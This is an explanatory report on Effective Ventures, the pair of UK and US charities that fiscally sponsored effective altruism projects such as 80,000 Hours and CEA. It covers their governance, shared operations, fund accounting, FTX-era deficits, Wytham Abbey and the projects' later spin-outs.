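# Effective Ventures: two charities, their sponsored projects and their shared legal risk

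## The two charities called Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures (EV) is the shared name of two charities: Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or EV UK, and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc., or EV US. Together they hosted about a dozen projects in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. The best known are 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum. In November 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to a major EV donor, went bankrupt. A year later the boards of both charities decided to move every project into its own organisation.

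A legal entity can own property, employ people, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. EV UK and EV US are legal entities, but what their boards called "projects" were not. For example, 80,000 Hours had its own name, website, leader and budget while it belonged to EV, but if it hired a researcher, the legal employer was one of the two charities. In Effective Ventures' *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, a public statement from January 2023, the boards acknowledged that many people in the movement thought the projects were separate nonprofits.

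### How there came to be two

Jeff Kaufman's *CEA Disambiguation* (2022) traces the umbrella organisation to 2011, when effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations. Giving What We Can encouraged people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours advised them on careers. Their organisers wanted to incorporate, so they created the Centre for Effective Altruism to hold both. The movement took its name from the Centre, which became a company in February 2012 and a registered charity that November, and is now called EV UK. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, still uses the two original projects as its examples of what the charity does.

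EV UK is a company limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum towards the company's debts if it closes. EV UK's directors under company law are also its trustees under charity law, and they elect new trustees themselves, according to EV UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022).

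EV US, the later of the two charities, was formed in 2013 with New Jersey as its legal home, according to Effective Ventures' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023). Civic Intelligence's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* shows that the philosopher Peter Singer, then the charity's president, signed its first tax return, for 2013, only in July 2015. The charity had assets of one dollar. It was recognized as tax-exempt in February 2015, according to PlainCharity, a website that republishes official data. It began receiving money that year, and the filings in ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa* show revenue of $672,035 for 2015 and $75.8 million for the year to June 2022. The treasurer on the earliest returns was Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded FTX and had left the board by the end of 2019.

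EV US is a New Jersey corporation and a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which exempts charitable, educational and similar organisations from income tax. Donors can deduct gifts to such organisations from their taxable income. A public charity draws on a broad range of supporters, whereas a private foundation typically depends on one family or company and faces stricter rules.

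Tax relief was the main reason for having a charity in each country. British taxpayers have to give to a charity established in the UK to use Gift Aid, which lets the charity reclaim income tax on the donation. Americans generally have to give to an American charity to get a deduction. Large funders split their support accordingly. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was EV's largest source of grants, recommended $3,543,240 for CEA through the American charity, as its *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support EVF USA* records, and $3,342,240 through the British one at the same time.

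Employment was also split between the two charities. CEA could not hire anyone itself, but having a charity in each country let it have staff in both the UK and the US. A local entity is not always necessary for tax purposes, though. EV UK also has Dutch status as a tax-deductible charity (Effective Ventures, *EV's Structure and Charitable Status*), which it obtained without a third charity in the Netherlands.

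### Two meanings of "CEA"

The umbrella body began to run its own conferences, online forum and support for local groups. In time the team behind this work became an organisation called CEA inside a charity also called CEA. People meant the team when they said "CEA runs EA Global", the movement's main conference, but the charity when they said "80k is part of CEA".

In September 2022 the board renamed the charity, and the team kept the old name. EV Ops, the shared operations staff, mentioned the change at the top of a post about its own new name. A reader asked whether the change affected the legal entity, the public brand or both. The boards conceded in January 2023 that the announcement had been unclear and compared the change to Google's creation of the name Alphabet for its parent company.

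The American charity took longer to change its name. It still filed its tax return of May 2023 as Centre for Effective Altruism USA Inc. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Harvard Square Coworking Space 2023*, which records a $7,644,020 grant for an office in Harvard Square, notes that this grant and one from August 2022 went to the same organisation under different names.

The ambiguity affected arguments about responsibility. EV UK had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, in April 2022 as a conference venue, and the purchase drew criticism that December. One commenter told Kaufman that it made no difference whether people blamed "CEA" or "EVF", since there was one organisation with one board, though there were in fact two boards. Kaufman disagreed. He argued that project leaders had about as much independence as chief executives, so people should direct their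 disapproval at the trustee who had driven the purchase, the trustees who had accepted it and the foundation that had funded it. One reason to keep the names apart is that CEA, the project, could not buy a house, as the commenter rightly said, and its managers had not made the decision.

### The projects in November 2022

When FTX failed, EV hosted eleven projects and three independent researchers. The table shows which charity hosted ten of the projects in the year to June 2022, according to EV UK and, for Asterisk and the joint projects, EV US. The eleventh was BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

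| Project | Work | Host charity |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Career research and advice | Both |
| Asterisk | Quarterly magazine | EV US |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Conferences, local groups, online forum | Both |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research and training in AI policy | Both, mainly EV UK |
| EA Funds | Grants to small and early-stage projects | Both |
| Forethought Foundation | Research on global priorities | Mainly EV UK |
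| Giving What We Can | Giving pledges and a donation platform | Both |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to large donors | Both |
| Non-Trivial | Education for teenagers | EV UK |
| Wytham Abbey | Conference venue | EV UK |

Half of these ten projects were recent. The Centre for the Governance of AI moved from the University of Oxford to EV in late 2021, and Longview became a joint project in January 2022. Asterisk, Non-Trivial and Wytham Abbey joined in the year to June 2022. The structure had been designed for two small student-era groups in Oxford, but it now included a magazine, a country house and several grantmakers.

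### Sole membership and its end

For part of this period, the British charity controlled the American one. EV UK was the sole member of EV US in the year to June 2022, meaning that it held all the membership rights. According to Effective Ventures, this allowed EV UK to appoint and remove EV US's directors, and certain major decisions at EV US needed EV UK's approval. EV UK's role resembled that of a parent company, but EV US remained a separate legal entity with its own board, property and debts.

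A parent normally has to publish consolidated accounts, which combine its own figures with those of the bodies it controls and cancel out payments between them. EV UK did so for the year to June 2022, and £83 million of the £138 million it reported as income was EV US's. In December 2022 EV UK gave up its membership of EV US, which ended its control. It no longer had a reason to consolidate, so EV UK (2023) presented accounts for EV UK alone for the year to June 2023. EV UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* gives the same explanation for not consolidating.

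EV US described the membership as temporary in a return that its president signed in May 2023, five months after the arrangement had ended. The description is still plausible, because EV US disclosed the membership in answer to a question about significant changes to its governing documents since the previous return, which suggests that the arrangement was new. Before that, the charities had been linked largely through individuals. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the British charity, is listed as chair of the American board in every filing from 2016 to June 2021.

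Since the membership ended, a written affiliation agreement has governed how the charities work together. Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later said that it covered the independence of the two boards, the sharing of resources and communication between the charities. Such an agreement is much weaker than membership, because it commits two independent bodies to cooperate but gives neither board the power to dismiss the other.

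Robinson's reason for the separation was regulatory clarity. A regulator wants to know that the charities in its own country follow its rules, which differ between Britain and the United States. If it is unclear who governs whom, answering questions about it may take a charity a lot of time and legal fees. Robinson said the collapse of FTX made the boards look harder at governance and compliance, but was not the direct cause of the separation. Robinson also thought that EV could and should have made the change much earlier. Doing it during a crisis meant paying lawyers to work fast, and it was hard to find staff willing to do such stressful work.

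Independence also made coordination harder, because two boards and two chief executives now had to agree. Before the crisis, neither charity had a chief executive. Project leaders reported directly to the boards, which made the decisions that affected a whole charity. In January 2023 EV UK had five trustees and EV US had three directors, seven people in all because one sat on both boards. Howie Lempel became chief executive of EV UK in November 2022 and Robinson of EV US in January 2023, which cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two. Robinson considered this a real improvement and recalled very few disagreements with Lempel, but warned that a double structure invites friction, especially when a crisis calls for quick decisions, and that anyone designing one should take the difficulty of coordination seriously. The difficulty of working out procedures between two charities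 and many international projects contributed to the later decision to close EV.

The arrangement is not unusual. Robinson compared it to Oxfam, a confederation of 21 affiliates, each with its own board and chief executive, overseen by an international board and director. After December 2022, EV had no board or director above its two charities.

### One organisation or two?

EV UK and EV US were always legally separate organisations, even while one controlled the other. A donation, employment contract or lawsuit involved EV UK or EV US, since "Effective Ventures" could not itself be a party. Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, wrote in a reply to Kaufman that EV was "not an organisation in itself" but a term for two distinct entities.

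It is less clear how separate the boards were. While EV UK was sole member, its trustees had final authority over who ran EV US. After December 2022 each board had final authority over its own charity, but they still shared people. Nick Beckstead, who also ran FTX's charitable foundation, sat on both until August 2023. Effective Ventures also lists Lincoln Quirk, an entrepreneur who joined the British board in May 2023, as a member of the American board. Robinson was company secretary of EV UK from February to July 2023 while running EV US. Sharing directors does not merge the charities, since each director owes a duty to the charity whose business is being discussed, but it does make it harder for an outsider to see the boards as independent.

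Both charities used the name Effective Ventures, and most people met them only through a project, so to the public they could seem like one organisation or a dozen. The legal notice on the Centre for Effective Altruism's website describes "separate charities that collaborate closely" under that name. 80,000 Hours, a project that has since become independent, lists two former parent organisations in its *Financial accounts* and links to separate audits for each.

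The boundary between the two charities was faintest among their staff. Most of the larger projects were joint, so colleagues under one leader could have different employers. The overlap extended to EV US's officers. According to its return for the year to June 2022, EV US paid nothing to its president, Max Dalton, or its secretary, Joshua Axford. They received $169,625 and $180,012 respectively from a related organisation, and EV UK was the only one that EV US listed. Dalton was also the head of CEA, and Axford was EV UK's company secretary. The overlap continued after the membership ended. Benjamin Esche, EV UK's head of finance, was EV US's treasurer until June 2024, according to ProPublica. A single operations team, EV Ops, looked after both charities' projects.

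## How fiscal sponsorship and the shared operations team worked

EV acted as the fiscal sponsor of its projects. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lends its legal and tax status to a project, so a new project can start work without first registering as a charity.

### Two kinds of sponsorship

In the United States, forms of fiscal sponsorship are labelled with letters. In Model A, the project is part of the sponsor, which accepts the project's donations, employs its staff, owns its assets and is liable for its debts. In Model C, the project is a separate entity without tax-exempt status. Donors give to the sponsor, which makes grants to the project and checks that it spends them on charitable work. The project hires its own staff and signs its own contracts. A Model C project is legally responsible for its own actions, but someone with a claim against a Model A project has to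 sue the sponsor.

EV used Model A fiscal sponsorship. EV UK counted the projects' staff as its own employees, 109 people on average in the year to June 2024, and reported each project's money as a fund within its own accounts. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two research centres at the University of Oxford, were outside bodies that shared an office with EV UK and sometimes received grants from it. EV UK called them affiliates and did not employ their staff or owe their debts.

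Giving What We Can was part of EV UK until it became a separate British charity in the year to June 2025. According to the accounts, EV UK paid it £4,908,020 in grants that year. EV UK had reported no grants to it the year before, because a charity cannot make a grant to a part of itself.

### Hiring, donations, leases and grants

When CEA found someone it wanted to hire, for example, the employment contract came from EV UK or EV US, depending on where the person would work. EV Ops sent the contract and ran the payroll. If the new employee needed a British work visa, EV UK had to sponsor them because it was the employer.

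Donors who wanted to support CEA gave to one of the two charities, which held the money for CEA's use. Even money to help CEA leave EV had to go to EV. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant to EV UK for this purpose, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $990,000 to EV US at the same time.

CEA could not be a tenant either. EV UK held the leases on the offices that it and its projects used. As of June 2024, those leases committed EV UK to £3,472,160 in future rent. CEA's Oxford staff work in Trajan House, which is also EV UK's registered address.

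CEA also makes grants, for example to people who organise local and national effective altruism groups. Its British grants came to £1,850,213 in the year to June 2025. CEA's staff chose the recipients, but EV UK was the party to each grant agreement, so its trustees had to deal with any conflicts of interest. One trustee, Patrick Gruban, had been co-director of Effective Altruism Germany, which received £425,084 from EV UK that year. EV UK disclosed the connection and said Gruban took no part in approving the grants.

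Fund managers at EA Funds, which makes grants to small projects, could only recommend grants. EV checked each recommendation for legal and other problems before paying the grant, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, an April 2025 announcement by Caleb, Zach and Oscar.

### Who made the decisions

Trustees of a British charity can delegate decisions, but they remain responsible for them. EV could therefore promise its projects a great deal of independence while its boards kept final authority over them. Project leaders normally set their own strategies and chose their own staff, and the boards rarely needed to use that authority.

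After FTX failed, the board ordered Giving What We Can to stop a campaign to recruit new donors to its giving pledge. Luke Freeman, who led the project, attributed the order to a cautious general rule and the board's lack of time to consider exceptions.

The shortage of time came partly from the structure. Before the charities had chief executives, volunteer board members did that work. They gave EV more hours than most charity trustees do, but divided them among so many projects that each got less attention than it would have from its own board. Even after the chief executives arrived, the boards held hour-long meetings twice a week for many months. EV also had no policy for what to do if one project endangered the others, for example by running out of money or attracting bad publicity.

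In early 2023 EV UK adopted a written Scheme of Delegation. According to EV UK, the scheme sets out how the board delegates powers to each project's leader and to the head of the charity, whose title later changed from chief executive to director of operations. Project leaders had been using such powers for years, so the scheme probably clarified their powers more than it extended them. They could now look up whether a decision needed approval. The board's authority stayed the same, since a board can usually take back powers it has delegated.

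Project leaders had some influence over the boards in return. When the boards recruited new members, they told the leaders who the finalists were and gave them time to object.

### The argument about independence

A critic on the effective altruism forum argued that EV's structure gave its board central control over the movement's strategy. The critic also accused EV's projects of promoting one another without disclosing the connection. Giving What We Can recommended funds managed by two EV projects, EA Funds and Longview. One of EA Funds' funds had granted $177,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. EV's website introducing effective altruism linked to 80,000 Hours but not to Probably Good, a competing careers service.

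A researcher at Giving What We Can replied that the organisation chose its recommendations using published criteria and advice from five evaluators, and that it disclosed its connection to the two EV evaluators on its website. The critic apologised for missing this. The critic also withdrew the claim about central control, accepting that EV's purpose was to share resources such as operations and oversight. The grant was a doubtful example because it dated from July 2021, before the Centre for the Governance of AI joined EV late that year.

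Other parts of the criticism held up better. One reader pointed out that the disclosure was not on the page where donors saw the recommendations, so it was easy to miss. The critic still thought the projects had too little protection from interference. Giving What We Can was under no obvious pressure, but legally its independence depended on the restraint of whoever sat on the board. The replies showed that the trustees generally left the projects alone, but did not show that they were obliged to.

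### EV Ops

Much of the practical benefit of joining EV came from EV Ops. It started as a two-person operations team at CEA and soon took on work for 80,000 Hours, EA Funds, the Forethought Foundation and Giving What We Can. As it added newer and smaller projects, it made less sense as part of CEA, and it separated in late 2021. EV Ops was not a legal entity, so its management changed but its staff kept the same employer. It had six teams when it took its present name in September 2022.

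EV Operations, to give the team its full name, lists five on its website:

- Executive handled legal and governance matters and supported the boards.
- Finance tracked each project's spending and how long its money would last.
- Staff Support dealt with contracts, visas, payroll and benefits.
- Systems processed grants and looked after databases and cybersecurity.
- Property managed the offices and other buildings.

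The sixth team was probably Fiscal Sponsorship, which CEA mentioned in a mid-2022 update, when it was planning to hire someone to lead the team.

The arguments for such a team are speed and economies of scale. A new project could use EV's charity registration, payroll and bank accounts from the start, along with a small share of a specialist's time. A project with five staff will occasionally need a lawyer, an accountant and an immigration adviser, but cannot keep any of them busy, and one generalist is unlikely to be good at all three jobs. In mid-2022 EV Ops was processing more than 30 visas, ten times as many as in the previous quarter, and was about to recruit an immigration solicitor, a post few of the projects could have justified alone.

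How much time a sponsor saves depends on the project. A small American group that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can apply for tax exemption with a short form, so it may gain little from a sponsor. A project that wants staff and donors in two countries would have much more to set up on its own.

Some of the other benefits are hard to measure. According to CEA, EV Ops surveyed people who worked at Trajan House and concluded that the office made them about 12% more productive. This result encouraged EV Ops to look into opening offices in Boston and New York. But respondents had to guess how much they would have done elsewhere, and those who liked the office may have overestimated its effect.

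It is not clear how EV Ops chose its projects, as the announcement gave no criteria. EV Ops invited applications from "a wide range of projects looking to do good" but warned that it was close to capacity. It also supported a few projects of one or two people, which it hoped might grow into organisations. One reader asked what the criteria were, having noticed that about half of the projects focused on the long-term future and the rest had mixed aims, but none worked only on present-day problems.

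### How thin the team was

EV Ops had only recently begun to catch up with the growth of the projects. In 2021 it had five people, who struggled with the work and said they should have started hiring sooner. In the first half of 2022 it grew from 7 to 20 full-time-equivalent staff. By then it was supporting more than 120 staff in 11 organisations, and CEA expected the budget that EV Ops managed to grow from $40 million to $80 million in a year. EV Ops had also hired two more grant administrators, partly to process grants from FTX's charitable foundation.

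The operations team had twenty people but lacked senior specialists. EV's only in-house lawyer started in July 2022, four months before FTX failed. She covered every project that operated in the UK, and EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. In the middle of that year, the finance team was still waiting for its head of finance to start. After the crisis began, EV hired a full-time legal team and more experienced finance managers.

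CEA's later staffing gives a rough idea of what EV Ops might have needed. At the end of 2025, 16 of CEA's 66 staff worked in operations, or about one for every three colleagues, according to its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar (2026). In mid-2022, EV Ops had about one for every six people it supported. A shared team should need fewer people, so some of the difference reflects economies of scale. But CEA chose to build a much larger team for itself after several years of experience with EV Ops, which suggests that the shared team was also too small.

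### What a project needed in order to leave

Once the boards had decided, in November 2023, to make the projects independent, every project leader had to replace what EV had been providing.

Giving What We Can registered a charity in the United States, began registering others in the UK and Canada, and had to recruit new boards. Its brand, website, databases, contracts and donation platform had to move to the new charities. Although Giving What We Can had existed since 2009, longer than EV, it needed a legal transfer to keep its name. The charities and funds that raised money on the donation platform had to sign up again with the new entities.

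80,000 Hours set up two entities, a nonprofit company for its main operations and a foundation. Each has its own board, but according to 80,000 Hours, the company's board included a former member of an EV board, and the foundation's included EV's general counsel.

Moving staff was slow because each person needed a new employer. A British employer must have its own licence to sponsor work visas, so a project could not take EV UK's licence with it. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced its departure in January 2024, it expected the process to take 12 to 24 months, citing visas, new legal structures, hiring and intellectual property. CEA also needed an operations team, and Zach and Oscar reported that nine members of EV Ops moved to it in 2025.

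EA Funds was the least able to leave on its own. It had a turnover of at least eight figures and made grants in many countries, but it had only two full-time employees because most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. Caleb and colleagues judged it most likely to survive as part of CEA. Donations to each of its four funds would stay restricted to that fund after the merger. They planned to stop processing new grants in June and July 2025, during the changeover. They also acknowledged that the merger might make it harder for projects that compete with CEA to get funding, a concern similar to the earlier complaint about EV.

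The merger and CEA's departure from EV were both planned for 1 July 2025. The departure was delayed, so the two projects merged while still part of EV. This was a small legal step because both already belonged to the same charities.

The table shows when each project completed its move. For Longview it shows only the latest likely date, because Longview's fund at EV UK was empty by the end of June 2024. Giving What We Can's date comes from the project itself, EA Funds' date from Zach and Oscar, and the other dates from EV UK.

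| Project | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Became independent | Probably by June 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | Became independent | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Became independent | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought Foundation | Became independent | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Became independent | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Became independent | 11 April 2025 |
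| EA Funds | Merged into CEA, within EV | 1 July 2025 |

The Wytham Abbey conference venue closed instead. The project had lost the support of its main funders, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). EV UK then took until November 2025 to find a buyer for the building.

### The charities in 2026

By February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the only project left in EV, and it hoped to leave in the first half of the year. A reader asked why it still wanted to leave, since it now had EV to itself. Zach and Oscar replied that they wanted a legal structure designed for CEA. One benefit is that it will need only one chief executive instead of two. In April 2026 CEA was still listed as an EV project on its website. Whether it has left since then is unconfirmed.

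EV UK was still on the Charity Commission's register in May 2026 but had become much smaller. It employed 68 people on average in the year to June 2025, down from 109 the year before. Its future rent commitments fell from almost £3.5 million to £55,261, mainly because it transferred two leases. EV UK's trustees do not intend to sponsor new projects and expect to wind the charity down in 2026 or later. EV US has also stopped taking on projects and will probably close.

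## Separate budgets inside one charity

The two charities held all the projects' money, but one project could still run short while others had plenty. EV UK kept its projects' budgets separate through fund accounting, recording income, spending and a running balance for each purpose. A fund is a set of entries in the accounts, so it does not need its own bank account.

### Restricted, general and designated funds

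Most of the projects' money was in restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose they were given for. If someone gave £10,000 for 80,000 Hours, EV UK could not spend it on CEA's conferences unless the donor agreed. The purpose can also be narrower than a whole project. Giving What We Can had one fund for its running costs, including staff pay, and another for donations passing through its platform to other charities. In June 2024, two months before the project left EV, the first fund held £86,761 and the second £6,282,264, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*.

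Trustees can spend general funds on any of the charity's purposes. EV UK used them to pay for central services and to cover shortfalls. Designated funds are also unrestricted, but the trustees have set them aside for a particular use and can reverse that decision later. EV UK's only large designated fund was for Wytham Abbey, the country house near Oxford.

EV UK used to count grants for CEA and for running EA Funds as general money, because donors had given them to a charity that was itself called the Centre for Effective Altruism. As the charity grew, donors increasingly meant this money for the two projects alone. In the year to June 2023 EV UK therefore moved £6.8 million of it into restricted funds, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). This change caused most of that year's fall in EV UK's free reserves (unrestricted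 money that is neither designated nor tied up in property and equipment), from £11.8 million to £1.6 million. The earlier figure had therefore overstated how much spare money the trustees had.

### Income and spending

The table shows EV UK's finances without those of EV US. The last three columns give the balances at the end of each year.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | General | Designated | Restricted |
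|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £55.7m | £35.8m | £14.6m | £15.0m | £13.6m |
| 2023 | £62.0m | £58.3m | £5.4m | £13.5m | £28.0m |
| 2024 | £31.7m | £35.3m | £0.7m | £14.7m | £27.8m |
| 2025 | £12.1m | £37.5m | £0.1m | £6.1m | £11.7m |

The Charity Commission's register shows a much larger income for the year to June 2022, £140.6 million. Like the consolidated accounts, that total covers both charities. It also includes £27.8 million in net assets that EV US already held when EV UK gained control of it in July 2021, which EV UK had to record as a donation. EV UK's income rose by 11% between 2022 and 2023, but the register's figures for those years show a fall of more than half.

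EV US was about as large as EV UK. In the year to June 2022 it had an income of £57.3 million, close to the $75.8 million on its American tax return. It spent £40.7 million and ended the year with £44.4 million, of which £28.2 million was restricted, according to EV UK. Donors gave it £6.0 million in cryptocurrency that year, and it sold only £0.5 million of this immediately. Its policy was to sell at once unless the donor asked it to wait. It lost £5.2 million on cryptocurrency that year, apparently from unrestricted money, because the charities classified the cryptocurrency they still held as unrestricted.

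EV UK's income fell by half in the year to June 2024. About four-fifths of the fall came from Open Philanthropy, whose grants dropped from £39.0 million to £14.4 million. The projects had separate budgets, but many depended on Open Philanthropy for funding.

### Charging projects for central services

EV UK's policy was to divide shared costs according to use. It allocated the cost of central staff by the time they spent on each activity. Many fiscal sponsors instead charge a percentage of each project's income, which would have been expensive for a project such as EA Funds that passed most of its income on as grants.

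EV UK explained that the accounts record the charges as reductions in the projects' income, with matching income in the general fund. If a project raised £1 million and used £100,000 of central services, its fund would show income of £900,000 and the general fund would show the other £100,000. The charity's total is correct, but the accounts don't show how much each project raised. 80,000 Hours had an income of minus £18,010 in the year to June 2025, during which it spent £5.1 million. Presumably it raised little through EV UK in the nine months before it left, and the charges exceeded what it raised.

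Support costs, the shared costs of running the charity, were £7.5 million, £6.2 million and £4.4 million in the three years to June 2025.

| Support costs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £1.73m | £2.42m | £1.53m |
| Professional fees | £1.94m | £1.74m | £0.51m |
| Office expenses | £0.98m | £0.44m | £0.50m |
| Contractors | £0.76m | £0.12m | £0.04m |
| Repairs and maintenance | £0.66m | £0.28m | £0.40m |
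| Rent | £0.48m | £0.30m | £0.53m |
| Other | £0.96m | £0.90m | £0.92m |
| Total | £7.51m | £6.20m | £4.43m |

In the year to June 2024, spending on salaries rose by 40% and spending on contractors fell by 84%, which fits EV's decision to hire its own lawyers and more experienced finance staff. Professional fees, which include outside lawyers and other advisers, were probably high in the first two years because of the FTX crisis, though EV UK did not break them down.

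Support costs fell more slowly than EV UK's other spending, so their share of what it spent on charitable activities rose from 14% in the year to June 2023 to 18% the year after. A charity needs an audit, a payroll and a board however many projects it has, so the projects that stayed longest risked paying a larger share of these costs.

The charges did not always cover the cost of central services. In the year to June 2024 the general fund received £1.4 million from all sources and spent £6.1 million, so central services used up most of the reserve meant to protect every project.

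### Why project funds went into deficit

A restricted fund is in deficit when a project has spent more than its fund has received. The charity has paid the difference from its other money. On 1 July 2022 ten of EV UK's restricted funds were in deficit, by £4.6 million in total. These were the six largest deficits:

| Fund | Deficit | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | £1,975,532 | Probably money held by EV US |
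| Global Priorities Institute | £963,621 | Office costs |
| Atlas Fellowship | £652,409 | Money held by EV US |
| Future of Humanity Institute | £650,257 | Office costs |
| Community Building Grants | £202,342 | A separate label for part of CEA's spending |
| Forethought Foundation | £100,741 | Grant agreed after the year end |

Few of these deficits were signs of a project in trouble. Longview was £5.6 million in credit across the two charities, but the money was not in the country where it was spending it. The Forethought Foundation's combined deficit was £2.1 million, much larger than its British one, after a year of marketing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. A grant that arrived after the year end covered the deficit.

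The two Oxford institutes, which were affiliates and not EV projects, had spent more than they expected on moving into Trajan House and owed their share of its rent and running costs. Both had reserves at the university and received money the following year to clear their deficits. Until then, EV UK was in effect lending £1.6 million to outside organisations.

EV UK could cover these deficits because it had £14.6 million in its general fund. But that fund still included the money for CEA and for running EA Funds, so those two projects were probably helping to finance the others without agreeing to it.

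The following year, EV UK moved £11.6 million from general to restricted funds, mostly for reasons other than rescuing projects in deficit.

| Reason for transfer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reclassifying money for CEA and EA Funds | £6,832,009 |
| Moving CEA's money to 80,000 Hours and Forethought | £3,341,240 |
| Covering two projects' deficits | £1,541,183 |
| Grants between projects, net | −£139,886 |
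| Total | £11,574,546 |

The second item was an exchange between the two charities. With the donor's permission, CEA gave £2,025,000 of its UK funds to 80,000 Hours and £1,316,240 to the Forethought Foundation, and received the same amounts from their US funds. Each project's total funds stayed the same, but 80,000 Hours and Forethought could now pay their UK costs for longer. Only the third item, 13% of the total, was money that EV UK's general fund lost to projects that could not pay their own costs.

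### The Atlas Fellowship

Most of that loss came from the Atlas Fellowship, a joint EV UK and EV US programme for high school students. EV UK spent £652,409 on it in the year to June 2022 and £751,250 the next year. It received no income for the project in either year, so the deficit reached £1,403,659. EV UK covered the full deficit with a transfer from unrestricted funds.

Atlas still had money when the first deficit appeared. Its donors had given £5.7 million to EV US, and in June 2022 the project was £4.1 million in credit across the two charities. EV US could have sent some of this to EV UK to cover the British costs, but FTX collapsed before it did so. EV US then set aside what was left and stopped spending it. Effective Ventures explained that EV UK then had to pay for its share of the project itself.

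The same thing happened on a smaller scale to Project Solve, another programme for young people. The FTX Foundation had paid EV US for it, but some of the spending was in Britain. EV UK covered a deficit of £137,524, and the project closed because it had no other funder. The magazine Asterisk also ran up a deficit in Britain while its money was in the United States, but EV US agreed a grant of £95,118 to clear it, so EV UK lost nothing.

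Leaders of joint projects could easily overlook a shortfall at one charity, because the combined budget could still show a healthy balance. Each charity had to pay its own bills and could not simply take the other's money.

### Spending money before it arrived

Some projects did not have the money in either country. Robinson later acknowledged that projects had spent money that FTX had promised but not yet paid. The accounts contain one clear example, Lakeside, an Oxford property that EV UK meant to use as accommodation. EV UK put £1.5 million into it in the year to June 2022, expecting the FTX Foundation to fund the project, but the grant never came. EV UK sold Lakeside for £1.2 million after June 2024.

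A promised grant is a weaker basis for a project's budget inside a shared charity than the project's leader may think. Suppose a project hires ten people because a donor has pledged £1 million, and the donor then goes bankrupt. EV UK still owes the staff their salaries and notice pay, whatever the project's balance. If the project cannot pay, the cost falls on general funds, which reduces the safety margin for other projects that had no part in the decision.

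After FTX failed, EV UK tightened its controls to ensure that each project had enough money to close in an orderly way if its funding stopped. It also adopted a policy of keeping at least three months of central operating costs in free reserves, in case funding changes left projects unable to pay their share.

The second rule did not hold for long. By June 2024, free reserves were minus £1.3 million, which EV UK regarded as temporary because it was selling its properties. It still met a separate target of holding at least six months of operating costs in net current assets (cash and money due soon, minus short-term debts). It had £26.5 million, or about nine months' worth. But nearly all of this belonged to restricted funds, so meeting the target was little evidence that the trustees could pay an unexpected bill.

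### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey shows how restricted money can become unrestricted. In the year to June 2022, EV UK received a £17 million grant for the project, and it bought the house on 1 April 2022 for just under £15 million. Because EV UK had bought the house as the donor wanted, the trustees decided that the restriction no longer applied to the building and moved its value into a designated fund. The rest of the grant stayed restricted and was available for running the venue.

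The house was expensive to run. EV UK spent £2.0 million on the project in the year to June 2023, including repairs to the heating, wiring and drains. The project hosted about 30 workshops and conferences that year, so the total came to roughly £66,000 an event. The trustees decided in March 2024 to close the project and sell the house.

EV UK first tried to sell the house for the price it had paid. Property valuers then advised a much lower price because the market had weakened since 2022. EV UK wrote down the value by £8.6 million in its accounts for the year to June 2025 and sold the house that November for £6 million, about 60% less than it had paid.

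The write-down came out of the designated fund, so it did not reduce any other project's budget. At first, the original grant and the venue's own income covered most of the running costs, with small contributions from projects that used the house. After the venue closed, the general fund paid most of the cost of the empty building. The amount for the year to June 2025 was £254,346 according to one part of the accounts and £279,816 according to another. The Centre for the Governance of AI also contributed £5,250 that year. Since part of the general fund's income came from charging projects for central services, some projects may have helped to pay for a house they did not use.

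### A hypothetical £5 million judgment

Funds determine which budget should bear a cost, but they do not limit what an outsider can claim from the charity. If a court awarded £5 million to someone injured at a CEA conference in Britain, EV UK as a whole would owe the full amount, even if it exceeded CEA's budget.

Suppose EV UK had lost such a case in June 2024 and had no insurance for it. It had £27.8 million in restricted funds and £15.4 million in unrestricted funds, made up of £0.7 million in general funds and £14.7 million in designated funds. The unrestricted funds were large enough to cover the judgment three times over, but almost all of that money was tied up in property. They included only £104,007 of cash and other current assets, against £1.4 million in short-term debts.

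EV UK would have had to sell its buildings. At the prices it later obtained, Wytham Abbey would have brought in £6.0 million and Lakeside £1.2 million. Adding £0.1 million of current assets and subtracting £1.4 million of debts leaves about £5.9 million. That would have covered the judgment with £0.9 million to spare, ignoring selling costs, but EV UK did not sell Wytham Abbey until November 2025. A creditor might not have waited that long, especially as EV UK had £23.0 million in the bank. A £10 million judgment would have left it about £4.1 million short even after both sales.

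Whether the creditor could then have taken restricted money depends on how EV UK held it. An English charitable company can own money outright or hold it on trust for a particular purpose. Creditors can generally claim money the company owns outright, but not money it holds on trust, unless their claim arose from carrying out that trust. A court would look at what the donor and the charity had agreed, not just at whether the fund was called "restricted" in the accounts, and might reach different answers for different grants. In the United States, the answer also depends on the terms of the gift and on state law.

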